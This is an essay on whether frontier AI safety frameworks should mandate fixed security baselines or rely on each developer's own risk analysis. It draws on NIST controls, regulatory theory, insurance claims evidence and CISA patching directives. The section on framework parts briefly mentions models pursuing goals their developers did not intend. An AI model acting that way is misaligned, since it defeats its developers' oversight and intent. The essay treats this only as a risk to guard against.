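# Baseline safeguards or bespoke risk analysis for frontier AI safety frameworks

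## What baselines, risk analysis and frontier safety frameworks are

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or attack power grids. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the best in existence. Companies began publishing these frameworks in late 2023, and legislators have since drawn on them.

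Whoever writes or mandates such a framework must decide who chooses the safeguards. One option is a baseline, a fixed list of safeguards that every covered organisation, or every one in a given tier, must have. The other is bespoke risk analysis, in which each organisation assesses its own threats and chooses safeguards based on that assessment. Cybersecurity practitioners have tried both for decades. They call a single security measure a control. Examples include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) and prompt patching (installing security fixes soon after a vendor releases them).

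A hospital following a baseline turns on multi-factor authentication because the baseline requires it. A hospital using bespoke analysis starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. It might conclude that its most likely attackers are criminals seeking a ransom, that they would get in through old scanners that cannot run modern login software, and that moving the scanners to a separate network is more worthwhile than adding another password rule. A baseline is easier to check, and it protects organisations that would have analysed their risks badly or not at all, but it misses risks specific to one organisation and becomes outdated. Bespoke analysis can identify risks like the old scanners, but the organisation judging the risk also pays for the safeguards, so it has an incentive to understate the risk.

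Many regimes fall between a fixed baseline and bespoke risk analysis. Tailoring means starting from a baseline and adding, removing or adjusting controls for stated reasons. A common adjustment is the compensating control, which replaces a required control because it meets the same aim.

The choice between baselines and bespoke risk analysis is separate from how rules are worded. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure to take ("install critical patches within two weeks"), while an outcome-based rule specifies the result and leaves the means open ("keep attackers from exploiting known flaws"). A baseline can contain either type. The choice is also separate from how compliance is checked. A regulator may rely on an organisation's own statement that it complies (attestation) or insist on an outside audit.

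### Rating, baseline and tailoring in the US catalogue

SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, shows how a baseline and tailoring fit together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal bodies, maintains it. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that it has 1,000 controls in 20 families. They found no equivalent for AI at the time and urged NIST or an industry body to write one.

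Agencies are not expected to adopt all thousand controls. A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), sorts part of the catalogue into three security baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls, but the baselines are optional for private firms.

An agency first rates how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality (outsiders read the data), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (the system goes down). Each gets a rating of low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three sets the level for the whole system. NIST calls this the high-water mark and justifies it by saying that a compromise of one property usually affects the others. For example, if federal staff use a console to dispatch rescue crews, a leak might do little harm (low), false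 data might do more (moderate), and an outage could cost lives (high), so the console counts as high-impact. It then gets the high baseline, which contains 370 controls and enhancements according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

One of them is AC-11, Device Lock, which stops a passer-by from using an unattended machine. It is absent from the low baseline and present in the moderate and high ones, so the console needs it, at least to begin with. Tailoring can then change that. NIST lists six activities:

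1. *Common controls.* The agency identifies controls that another part of the organisation already provides. Building guards may cover the dispatch room, but locking the console remains the job of whoever runs the console.
2. *Scoping.* The agency removes controls that do not fit, such as wireless rules for a system without wireless. A lock does fit a shared, networked machine. NIST also lets an agency reconsider a control that would interfere with its mission, though, and a dispatcher typing a password while a distress call waits is a fair example.
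3. *Compensating controls.* For some real-time applications NIST itself suggests extra physical security in place of a device lock. The agency keeps the room locked and staffed, explains why the screen lock would not work and how the replacement gives comparable protection, and accepts whatever risk is left.
4. *Parameters.* Many controls contain blanks. On office computers in the same system, where the lock stays, the agency decides how many idle minutes should pass before the screen locks.
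5. *Supplements.* The agency adds controls from outside the baseline where its threats call for them. Dual authorisation for access, under which two people must approve a sensitive action, is in none of the three baselines.
6. *Specification.* The agency writes down the detail that engineers need in order to build the control as intended.

The agency has to account for every control in the baseline. If it drops one, it records the reason in the system's security plan, which responsible officials approve. NIST does not let agencies remove controls arbitrarily or remove those that a law or federal policy requires. An agency can therefore depart a long way from the baseline, but it has to justify each departure, whereas pure bespoke analysis has no default list to depart from.

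Tailoring can also relax the requirements set by the high-water mark. If a system is moderate-impact only because of confidentiality and its availability rating is low, the agency may skip CP-2(1). That enhancement has the agency coordinate its contingency plan with related plans, and it supports only availability. The agency must justify the decision with a risk assessment. Device Lock is not on NIST's list of controls that can be downgraded this way.

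The baselines assume networked, general-purpose systems with several users, in an organisation with the staff to run the controls. NIST states that they do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced attackers, often working for states), although every tier includes awareness training about insiders. An organisation that faces either threat is likely to need more controls. This matters for AI developers because their most valuable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A developer that adopted even the high baseline unaltered would cover ordinary security but not the attackers it probably has most reason to fear.

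NIST also recognises an "organization-generated" approach, in which an organisation chooses controls without a predefined baseline. This is bespoke risk analysis, and frontier safety frameworks began much closer to it than to baselines.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says its members reserve their frameworks for a narrow class of risks. The model must add marginal risk, beyond what existing tools create; the harm must be severe and large in scale; there must be a credible path to it; and it must be harm that could happen quickly or be irreversible. Every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes models that pursue goals their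 developers did not intend or that automate AI research.

Risk analysis starts with threat modelling. Analysts either start from a disaster, such as an attack that sets off a financial crisis, and work back to what a model could contribute, or start from a model's abilities and work forward to possible misuse. The Forum recommends doing both. The resulting scenarios should be specific enough to distinguish low-skilled attackers using a model to produce a known chemical weapon from experts using one to design a new pathogen. Developers draw on expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises. They have no equivalent of the component failure records that nuclear engineers can use to estimate risk, and their estimates are mostly qualitative.

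A developer derives capability thresholds from its threat models. These are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario that leads to biological weapons. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. The Forum argues that this if-then structure spares developers from investing in safeguards too early but still commits them to act once a danger is near.

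Developers disagree about which reference point to use when judging whether risk is "low enough." Some measure against a fixed level of risk from a given date. Others measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already make possible. A developer that holds to a fixed level may lose ground to competitors with weaker safeguards. If each new model adds only a little risk, however, they will all pass a marginal-risk test while the total keeps rising. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of reference point as unresolved.

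The last part is governance, the arrangements meant to make a company follow its own policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies internal and external oversight and periodic updates as shared features, but also finds that some policies differ substantially.

Many of these documents stem from voluntary commitments that sixteen companies, from Amazon and OpenAI to Samsung and Zhipu, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, explain how it chose them, say which safeguards would keep risk below them, and assign people and money to the work. If no safeguard could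 keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

This is almost purely bespoke risk analysis. Governments may give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", but the company sets them and judges whether it has crossed them. The same text also contains something like a small baseline, a list of eight practices that all signatories affirm. These include red-teaming (having testers attack the model to expose its faults), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. The list sets no required level for these practices, so it is much less clear what would count as failing to invest in cybersecurity than what would count as failing a requirement that screens lock after ten minutes.

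At the same meeting, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The companies' own policies appeared first, but in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu from the original sixteen.

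### When to prescribe and when to require planning

Scholars of regulation studied this choice long before frontier AI existed. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three points at which a regulator can step in. It can tell firms what equipment or procedures to use (technology-based regulation), set the result they must reach (performance-based), or require them to study their own hazards and write a plan (management-based). A prescriptive baseline is technology-based, and a legal duty to carry out bespoke risk analysis is management-based.

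They predict that if firms have similar operations and stable technology, a regulator can work out a good measure once and mandate it for everybody. If results are cheap to measure, the regulator can set a target and let firms choose how to meet it. Where neither condition holds, the firm's knowledge of its own plant is more useful than the regulator's, and the case for mandatory planning is strongest. Their main example is food safety. Inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria on meat, and processing plants differ, so US rules require each plant to identify its own hazards, find the points in its process where it can remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level, and set and monitor limits at those points.

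A firm may still not want to plan, or to do what its plan recommends. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, Cp is the cost of planning and M is the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, and E(M) is the payoff it expects beforehand. Without regulation, a firm plans if E(M) is greater than Cp and follows the plan if M is greater than zero. Sometimes the regulator only needs to get firms to plan. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow the plans, and in one survey about 80% of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the usual case is harder because firms gain too little from planning and too little from acting on the plan. The regulator then has to enforce both, and the expected penalty for not acting has to be larger than the firm's loss from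 acting.

Enforcing only the second step, acting on what planning finds, can backfire. In one illustration, planning gives a firm a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to it. Without regulation, the firm expects to gain $100,000 from planning and will plan if doing so costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning finds a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million on it. The firm now expects to lose $100,000, so it prefers not to plan. An AI developer that must act on every danger it finds, but need not search for any, has the same incentive not to search.

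The results of frontier AI safety measures are very hard to measure, since success consists of catastrophes that do not happen. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls fixed guardrails for AI unrealistic, and the paper's press release, the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), says this is because AI is too heterogeneous. That is persuasive for AI as a whole, which runs from medical imaging to chatbots, but it is less obvious that the few companies training large general-purpose models in data centres differ too much for fixed guardrails. Those companies plainly lack stability over time. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

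The two conditions are more useful when applied to one safeguard at a time. Login security, patching and access logs look similar at every developer and change slowly, so on this theory a regulator can mandate them. There is no settled method for deciding when a model gives real help to a weapons builder, so the theory favours mandatory analysis for that problem.

The incentive problem probably applies in full. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that if a terrorist used an AI system to develop a bioweapon, society, not the developer, would bear the harm. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a regulator would then have to be able to judge the analysis itself, which is demanding. They cite a 2002 US government audit that found meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plants' safety plans.

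*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or regulator sets afterwards. "Do not exceed 90 km/h" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. Rules take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because each person has to work out what they mean and an adjudicator has to do it again later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can look up what it requires. A detailed rule is therefore worth the effort of writing when many people will apply it many times.

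Detailed rules are harder to justify for frontier AI because there are only about a dozen firms to regulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing a detailed rule costs $6 million more than writing a broad standard. The extra cost is $1,000 per firm if the rule applies to 6,000 firms, but $500,000 per firm if it applies to twelve. With so few firms, a regulator could also read every risk analysis closely, which would be impossible for thousands of shops or clinics. And because the field moves so fast, a detailed rule may need rewriting before its benefits have covered the cost of writing it.

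This argument has limits. The relevant number is how often someone applies the rule, and a single developer may make thousands of access decisions in a day. The security catalogues already exist, so borrowing from them adds little expense. Half a million dollars per firm is also small compared with the harms in question. Finally, a standard that gets its content after the event comes too late for an irreversible accident, so a regulator that relies on bespoke analysis would have to review that analysis before a model's release.

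### A break-even example

Some invented numbers help to show what the choice depends on. Suppose every firm faces two routes of attack. A shared route, the same everywhere, succeeds with a 10% chance each year. A route specific to the firm succeeds with a 5% chance. Adding the two gives a total of 15%. (Strictly that is the expected number of successful attacks. The chance of at least one, if the routes are independent, is 14.5%, and the difference does not affect the argument.)

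A baseline cuts the shared route's risk from 10% to 2% but leaves the specific route's risk at 5%, so the total is 7%. A firm that does bespoke analysis well finds both routes and cuts the risk from each to 2%, for a total of 4%. A firm that does it poorly reduces neither risk and stays at 15%. The share of firms that do the analysis well is p.

| Requirement | Firm that analyses well | Firm that analyses poorly | Average across firms |
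|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Bespoke analysis only | 4% | 15% | 15 − 11p |
| Both | 4% | 7% | 7 − 3p |

Bespoke analysis alone beats the baseline alone when 15 − 11p is less than 7, which means p must exceed 8/11, or about 73%. At least nine of twelve developers would have to do the analysis well. The threshold is high because a bad analysis is 8 points worse than the baseline, while a good one is only 3 points better.

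More generally, if the baseline removes *a* points of shared risk, and good analysis removes those plus *b* points of firm-specific risk, the break-even share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the risk from the firm-specific route is 20% instead of 5%, and good analysis still cuts it to 2%, *b* rises from 3 to 18 and the break-even share falls to 8/26, about 31%. A good part of the dispute over frontier AI is therefore about how much of the danger is common to all developers and how much is specific to each. The example also favours the baseline by assuming that every firm actually implements it. If a fifth of firms comply only on paper, the average gain falls from 8 points to 6.4, and the original break-even share falls from 73% to 58%.

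Requiring both does better than either alone for any p between zero and one. Firms that analyse well end up at 4%, as they would under bespoke analysis alone, and the baseline keeps the rest at 7%. This is 3p percentage points better than the baseline alone and 8(1 − p) points better than bespoke analysis alone. Food regulators in the United States similarly supplement each plant's own plan by testing meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* against fixed limits.

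Adding a baseline could do harm by crowding out analysis. Staff who document a checklist have less time to think about threats, and managers may assume that passing it means the work is finished. Coglianese and Lazer raise a related worry that very specific mandates remove the flexibility that made planning attractive. In the example, if 90% of firms analyse well without a baseline, the average risk is 5.1%, and adding a baseline increases it only if that share falls below about 63%. If only 75% analyse well without a baseline, the share would have to fall below about 8% for the average risk to increase. Crowding out is therefore mainly a worry for firms that already analyse risk very well.

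A baseline can also cost more than it saves. If 90% of firms analyse their risks well, adding the baseline reduces average risk by only 0.8 percentage points. If a successful attack costs $100 million, that reduction is worth $800,000 per firm per year, and a baseline that costs more than that to run is not worth the money. If 50% of firms analyse their risks well, the same baseline reduces average risk by 4 percentage points and is worth $4 million per firm per year.

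## Which security controls go with fewer breaches

The break-even example used invented figures for how much risk a baseline removes. Cybersecurity researchers have tried to estimate real ones. Much of their data comes from insurers and brokers, who know which clients were breached and often which controls those clients had.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies to find which controls most consistently performed best. They concluded that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, which would be a strong argument against baselines if correct. Their ranking of controls is better supported than that conclusion.

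### How the 18 studies compare

Woods and Seymour accepted a study only if its data came from real systems facing real attackers, it tested security controls, procedures or technologies, and its outcome mattered to the organisation as a whole. These criteria excluded tests of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular piece of malware, as well as paper exercises, such as one that checked 200 known flaws against the UK's Cyber Essentials controls on four imaginary networks. Woods and Seymour also excluded studies from before 2017 because threats had changed since then, notably with the rise of ransomware.

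Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from academics. The industry studies mostly counted insurance claims or ransomware incidents. The academic studies tended to count infected devices or abuse of a network, which may never cost the firm anything. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables, each with a coefficient linking a control to an outcome.

They could not average these coefficients because the studies measure different things. One reports a ratio of claim rates, another a change in the cost of a breach, and another a rise in infections. The controls also differ. "Hardening", for example, is a single broad question in one study and means closing network ports in another. So they grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies. This produces a ranking of controls, but it does not estimate how many percentage points of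 risk a baseline would remove.

### What ranked highest

The strongest predictor of security incidents was an organisation's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Among web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A firm cannot reduce much of its attack surface without shrinking, but it can harden its systems by closing unused ports, switching off risky services and enforcing safe settings.

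Patching speed came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running end-of-life software, which the vendor no longer patches, were 3.69 times more likely to make one, the highest ratio in the study.

Some of the clearest differences were between products. Firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers made claims at a rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for users of Google's. Coalition's customers with exposed devices from Fortinet, which sells virtual private networks for remote access, were three times as likely to make a claim. A baseline that requires a virtual private network would treat the Fortinet customers as compliant.

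The most detailed comparison of controls is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Marsh, an insurance broker, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among firms that answered "no" by the rate among firms that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

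Automated hardening had a ratio of 5.58, compared with 2.92 for privileged access management (limiting who holds administrator rights). But 96% of the firms had automated hardening, so the comparison group was only about one firm in 25. Firms without such a common control probably lacked many others too.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a mandate would add. Marsh gives an overall incident rate of 9.6%. If that rate applies to the same firms, and *r* is the rate among hardened firms, then 0.96*r* + 0.04 × 5.58*r* = 9.6%. This makes *r* about 8.1% and the rate among the other firms about 45%. Even if hardening caused the whole difference, extending it to every firm would lower the overall rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The same calculation for other controls ranks them very differently from Marsh.

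| Control | Marsh's ratio | Firms that have it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it | Fall in average if all firms had it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45.3% | 1.5 |
| Managing administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 5.3 |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 17.5% | 1.7 |
| Seven-day target for high-severity patches | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 4.6 |
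| Yearly phishing tests | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 15.6% | 0.7 |
| Seven-day target for critical patches | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 2.0 |

The falls in the last column are upper limits if each ratio partly reflects how well firms are run. They also can't be added together, because firms tend to adopt controls together. Still, they suggest that a baseline does the most good when it requires controls that are useful but uncommon. On these figures, a regulator would start with administrator rights and prompt patching, and would gain little from requiring phishing tests, which nine in ten firms already run.

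### How far to trust the ranking

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and few were designed to test cause and effect. Their results may reflect a selection effect, where the difference comes from which firms adopt a control rather than from the control itself. Marsh's data show signs of this. The ratio is higher for a seven-day target on high-severity flaws (2.19) than on critical flaws (1.57), although critical flaws are more dangerous. Fixing more flaws quickly may help, but firms that fix less severe flaws quickly are also likely to be the best-run firms in the sample.

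Ransom payments are further evidence of this. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore encrypted files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations with it are better at security generally, including recovery. The bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest in the top controls but still suffer many attacks because more criminals target them.

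Another concern is that insurers and brokers produced most of the evidence. None of the industry studies went through academic peer review, and one of the meta-review's two authors was affiliated with an insurer, although the paper lists no conflict of interest. Woods and Seymour reply that the findings favour tedious maintenance that is hard to sell, which is not what a vendor would want to find. That is a fair answer, but it helps less with what they call the searchlight effect, in which researchers study what they can measure. Researchers can scan a company's web and mail servers from outside without its cooperation, but they know much less about internal controls, which are a large part of what an AI developer would rely on to protect model weights.

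Even so, hardening and patching repeatedly rank near the top in studies that use different methods, and there are good technical reasons to expect this. I trust the high ranking of those two controls, but very little of the ranking below them.

### The multi-factor puzzle

Most people would put multi-factor authentication on a baseline first, but the evidence on it looks contradictory. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. At Google, prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet in Marsh's study of whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest effect of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour counted.

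Marsh McLennan asked firms three questions about multifactor authentication. Requiring it for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. The ratio was 0.85 for requiring it on administrator accounts and 0.84 for requiring it for the most sensitive data, so firms that did either had slightly more incidents than firms that did not. Marsh treats a ratio below one as no discernible effect. Firms that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

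Woods and Seymour offer two explanations. A company-wide roll-out may leave gaps, such as services that do not require the second factor or login cookies that never expire. And Marsh's clients may be larger organisations whose attackers have the means to bypass the second factor, for example by hijacking a victim's phone number.

The two figures may also be compatible as they stand. Multi-factor authentication protects logins, but an attacker can get in through an unpatched server instead. If 31% of incidents begin with a stolen login and the control stops 99% of those, total incidents fall by about 31%, and the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.31 × 0.99), or 1.44. Marsh does not report how many incidents began with a stolen login, so this is only a possibility, but it means that a low ratio for the organisation does not prove that the control failed.

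TechIntelPro reports that, in a later Marsh McLennan study, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication cut the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with standard versions. Either type would satisfy a rule that requires only "multi-factor authentication".

### Whether this counts against mandates

Woods and Seymour infer from such results that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The second claim follows only if a mandate can only make a firm say "yes" on a form. A regulator could instead require multi-factor authentication for every remote login, every administrator account and all the most sensitive data, specify a type that resists phishing, and send an auditor to test it. On Marsh's figures, the difference between these two kinds of mandate is roughly the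 difference between a ratio near one and a ratio of 1.44 or slightly better. The finding about implementation therefore supports precise, audited mandates as much as it counts against mandates in general.

The paper's wording on mandates varies. The abstract says that mandates are unlikely to work, while the conclusion reports no evidence to support mandating specific controls and even allows for mandates that steer organisations towards secure processes. The data can support only the weaker statement in the conclusion, because the studies compared organisations with different controls and did not compare organisations under different laws.

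Two of their results give some support to baselines. One is hardening, which Marsh defines as applying baseline security configurations to servers, applications and other components. Marsh asked whether software enforces those settings and restores them when they change. The highest-scoring control is therefore a list of required settings that software enforces, although each firm may write its own list.

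The other result comes from Gandal and colleagues, who asked organisations in Israel about their controls and about attacks in the previous year. Having six easy controls was associated with a drop from 80% to 42% in the share reporting an attack. The controls were a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, software that detects and responds to attacks on individual devices, no end-of-life software, and encryption of data, files and email. Of the results in the meta-review, this is the closest to a test of a whole baseline. The organisations reported their own controls and attacks, and those with all six controls were probably more careful, so the true effect could be much smaller.

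The argument against mandates is stronger when applied to how the rules are worded. Marsh's patching questions, for instance, asked about a firm's target, and a firm can have a seven-day target and miss it every time. An auditor who checked only for the target would still pass that firm. Rules can also specify the wrong thing. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* cites older NIST guidance, which recommended complex passwords and frequent resets, as an example of a control that seemed effective but turned out badly.

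Expert opinion is not much help in choosing which controls to put in a baseline. For *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 30 security practitioners about 20 common controls. Most respondents rated every control effective or very effective. When asked to pick the most effective, no more than seven of the 30 chose the same one.

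Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) nevertheless drew up a short list for local governments. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how staff chose three sources whose methods they trusted, gave each safeguard a point for every source that included it, and kept the top 12. Three of the 12 require multi-factor authentication, including one for administrator accounts, which scored 0.85 on its own in Marsh's study. None of the 12 requires prompt patching of ordinary software, which Woods and Seymour rank second. Both teams tried to follow the evidence but reached quite different priorities. CACR's method counts endorsements, so I give more weight to the claims data, though a legislator who had to choose quickly could defend either list.

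### A comparison of laws

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compares two kinds of security regulation. By the early 2000s, federal rules required US health and finance organisations to assess their own risks and write their own security plans. Most other sectors had no such rules. From 2003, states began passing laws that required organisations in every sector to tell people when their personal data leaked. These laws exempted encrypted data, so Thaw argues that in practice they worked as an order to encrypt. Health and finance organisations were then subject to both kinds of regulation, while most other sectors were subject only to the state laws.

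Thaw collected reports of 2,107 US breaches from 2000 to 2010, of which 810 were in health and finance. Reports rose as the state laws spread and fell after about mid-2008, nearly four times faster in the other sectors than in health and finance. Thaw interprets the slower fall as a sign that health and finance already had decent security and so had less room to improve. He infers that the blend of the two approaches may be up to four times as effective as the encryption rule alone.

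One slope is weak evidence for that conclusion, because organisations that were bad at improving would also show a slow fall. Thaw compares the number of breaches rather than the rate per organisation, so a smaller sector would show a shallower slope even if it improved at the same pace. The decline in health and finance was also not statistically significant (p = 0.12), which undermines the further claim that adding the encryption rule helped those sectors. Thaw acknowledges that moving the start date changes the ratio, but argues that a ratio of two would still matter. I would give the "four times" figure almost no weight.

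Thaw's interviews with nine chief information security officers, in 2008 and 2009, are more useful. One officer, at a large healthcare organisation, described encrypting 40,000 laptops in a very short time because of the state laws. Another account from healthcare describes security spending shifting from defences against network attacks to encryption, which Thaw compares to locking the bank vault and leaving the back window open. The shift is a real case of the crowding out that the break-even example allowed for, though the rapid laptop encryption was still an achievement.

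The same officers gave some support to specific rules. Regulators had not defined "reasonable" security, so the officers could not justify requests for money or for unpopular precautions. A definite requirement makes it easier to justify funding to the finance department.

### Patching and a baseline that changes

Patching is the best test of the argument against mandates, because Woods and Seymour use it as their example. They say a rule to patch every flaw within a fixed number of days would waste effort, since attackers never exploit about 95% of flaws. Limiting the rule to severe flaws helps less than one might expect, because the usual severity score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. They prefer public information that helps organisations decide what to fix first. One of their main examples is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity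 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains.

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive from 2021, created that catalogue and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in it, while private firms could treat it as advice. CISA added a flaw if it had an official identifier, reliable evidence of use in real attacks and a clear remedy. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not fix a machine in time had to take it off the network.

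This baseline changes with the threat. CISA aimed to update the list within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using a flaw. It did the threat analysis centrally, and agencies with weak analysts benefited as much as those with good ones. In the break-even example, a firm had to analyse well to improve on the fixed list, whereas here CISA does much of the analysis.

The case for such a list has become stronger as AI tools find more flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a count of 97,664 flaws recorded in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, whose own count had passed 100,000 by 13 November, attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. It estimates that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Flaws discovered by AI seem no more dangerous. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities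 Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited about 1% of them by July.

If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, a rule to patch everything requires about 71 fixes for each one that blocks an exploited flaw. CISA's 2021 directive put the share at under 4%, which means more than 25 fixes for each useful one. The two sources probably count differently, so the change between them means little, but either figure makes a blanket rule look wasteful. However, if the share holds steady while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubles. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

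A two-week deadline also looks slow. According to the 2021 directive, attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to study newly released patches and work out how to attack machines that do not have them yet.

CISA replaced the directive in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets each deadline by four questions:

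- Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every recorded flaw, and each agency works out the first for itself. The 16 possible combinations of answers map to five levels of urgency. According to Tenable, a security vendor, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, and it must also check whether someone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the next system upgrade. At one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new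 way*.

The new directive thus includes a small amount of bespoke analysis inside a mandatory rule. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering business impact alongside exploitation and exposure, but none of CISA's four questions covers how much the agency depends on the machine. A rescue-dispatch console and a canteen booking system with the same four answers get the same deadline, so an agency has to decide on its own to fix the console first.

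It is harder to tell whether mandatory deadlines get flaws fixed. CISA officials cite a Verizon report in which organisations fully fixed only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, with a median time of 43 days. Those figures cover organisations in general, including many that the directive doesn't bind, so they don't measure its effect. Agencies had to report their progress under the 2021 rules but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

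The new deadlines take effect 180 days after the directive, in early December 2026, so there are no results yet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

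## Cyber Essentials: five controls for every organisation

CISA's deadlines bind federal agencies, which have security staff. The UK has tried a simpler baseline that also has to work for firms with no security staff at all. Since June 2014 the government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five controls in place. A village accountant and a bank work from the same list:

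- *Firewalls.* Only secure and necessary network services are open to the internet.
- *Secure configuration.* The organisation changes default passwords and switches off services it does not need.
- *User access control.* Accounts belong to authorised people and reach only what those people need for their work.
- *Malware protection.* Devices block known malware and untrusted software.
- *Security update management.* The organisation installs fixes for known flaws.

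The five controls came out of investigations into attacks on several large organisations, according to *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and in each case at least one of the controls would have stopped the attack from progressing. The designers then chose a single threat model, an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) quotes the official definition of this "commodity-level" attack, in which the attacker works remotely without a login, exploits a known flaw with tools that anyone can download or buy, and needs no extensive specialist knowledge. Because the government did the threat modelling once, applicants do not have to do any.

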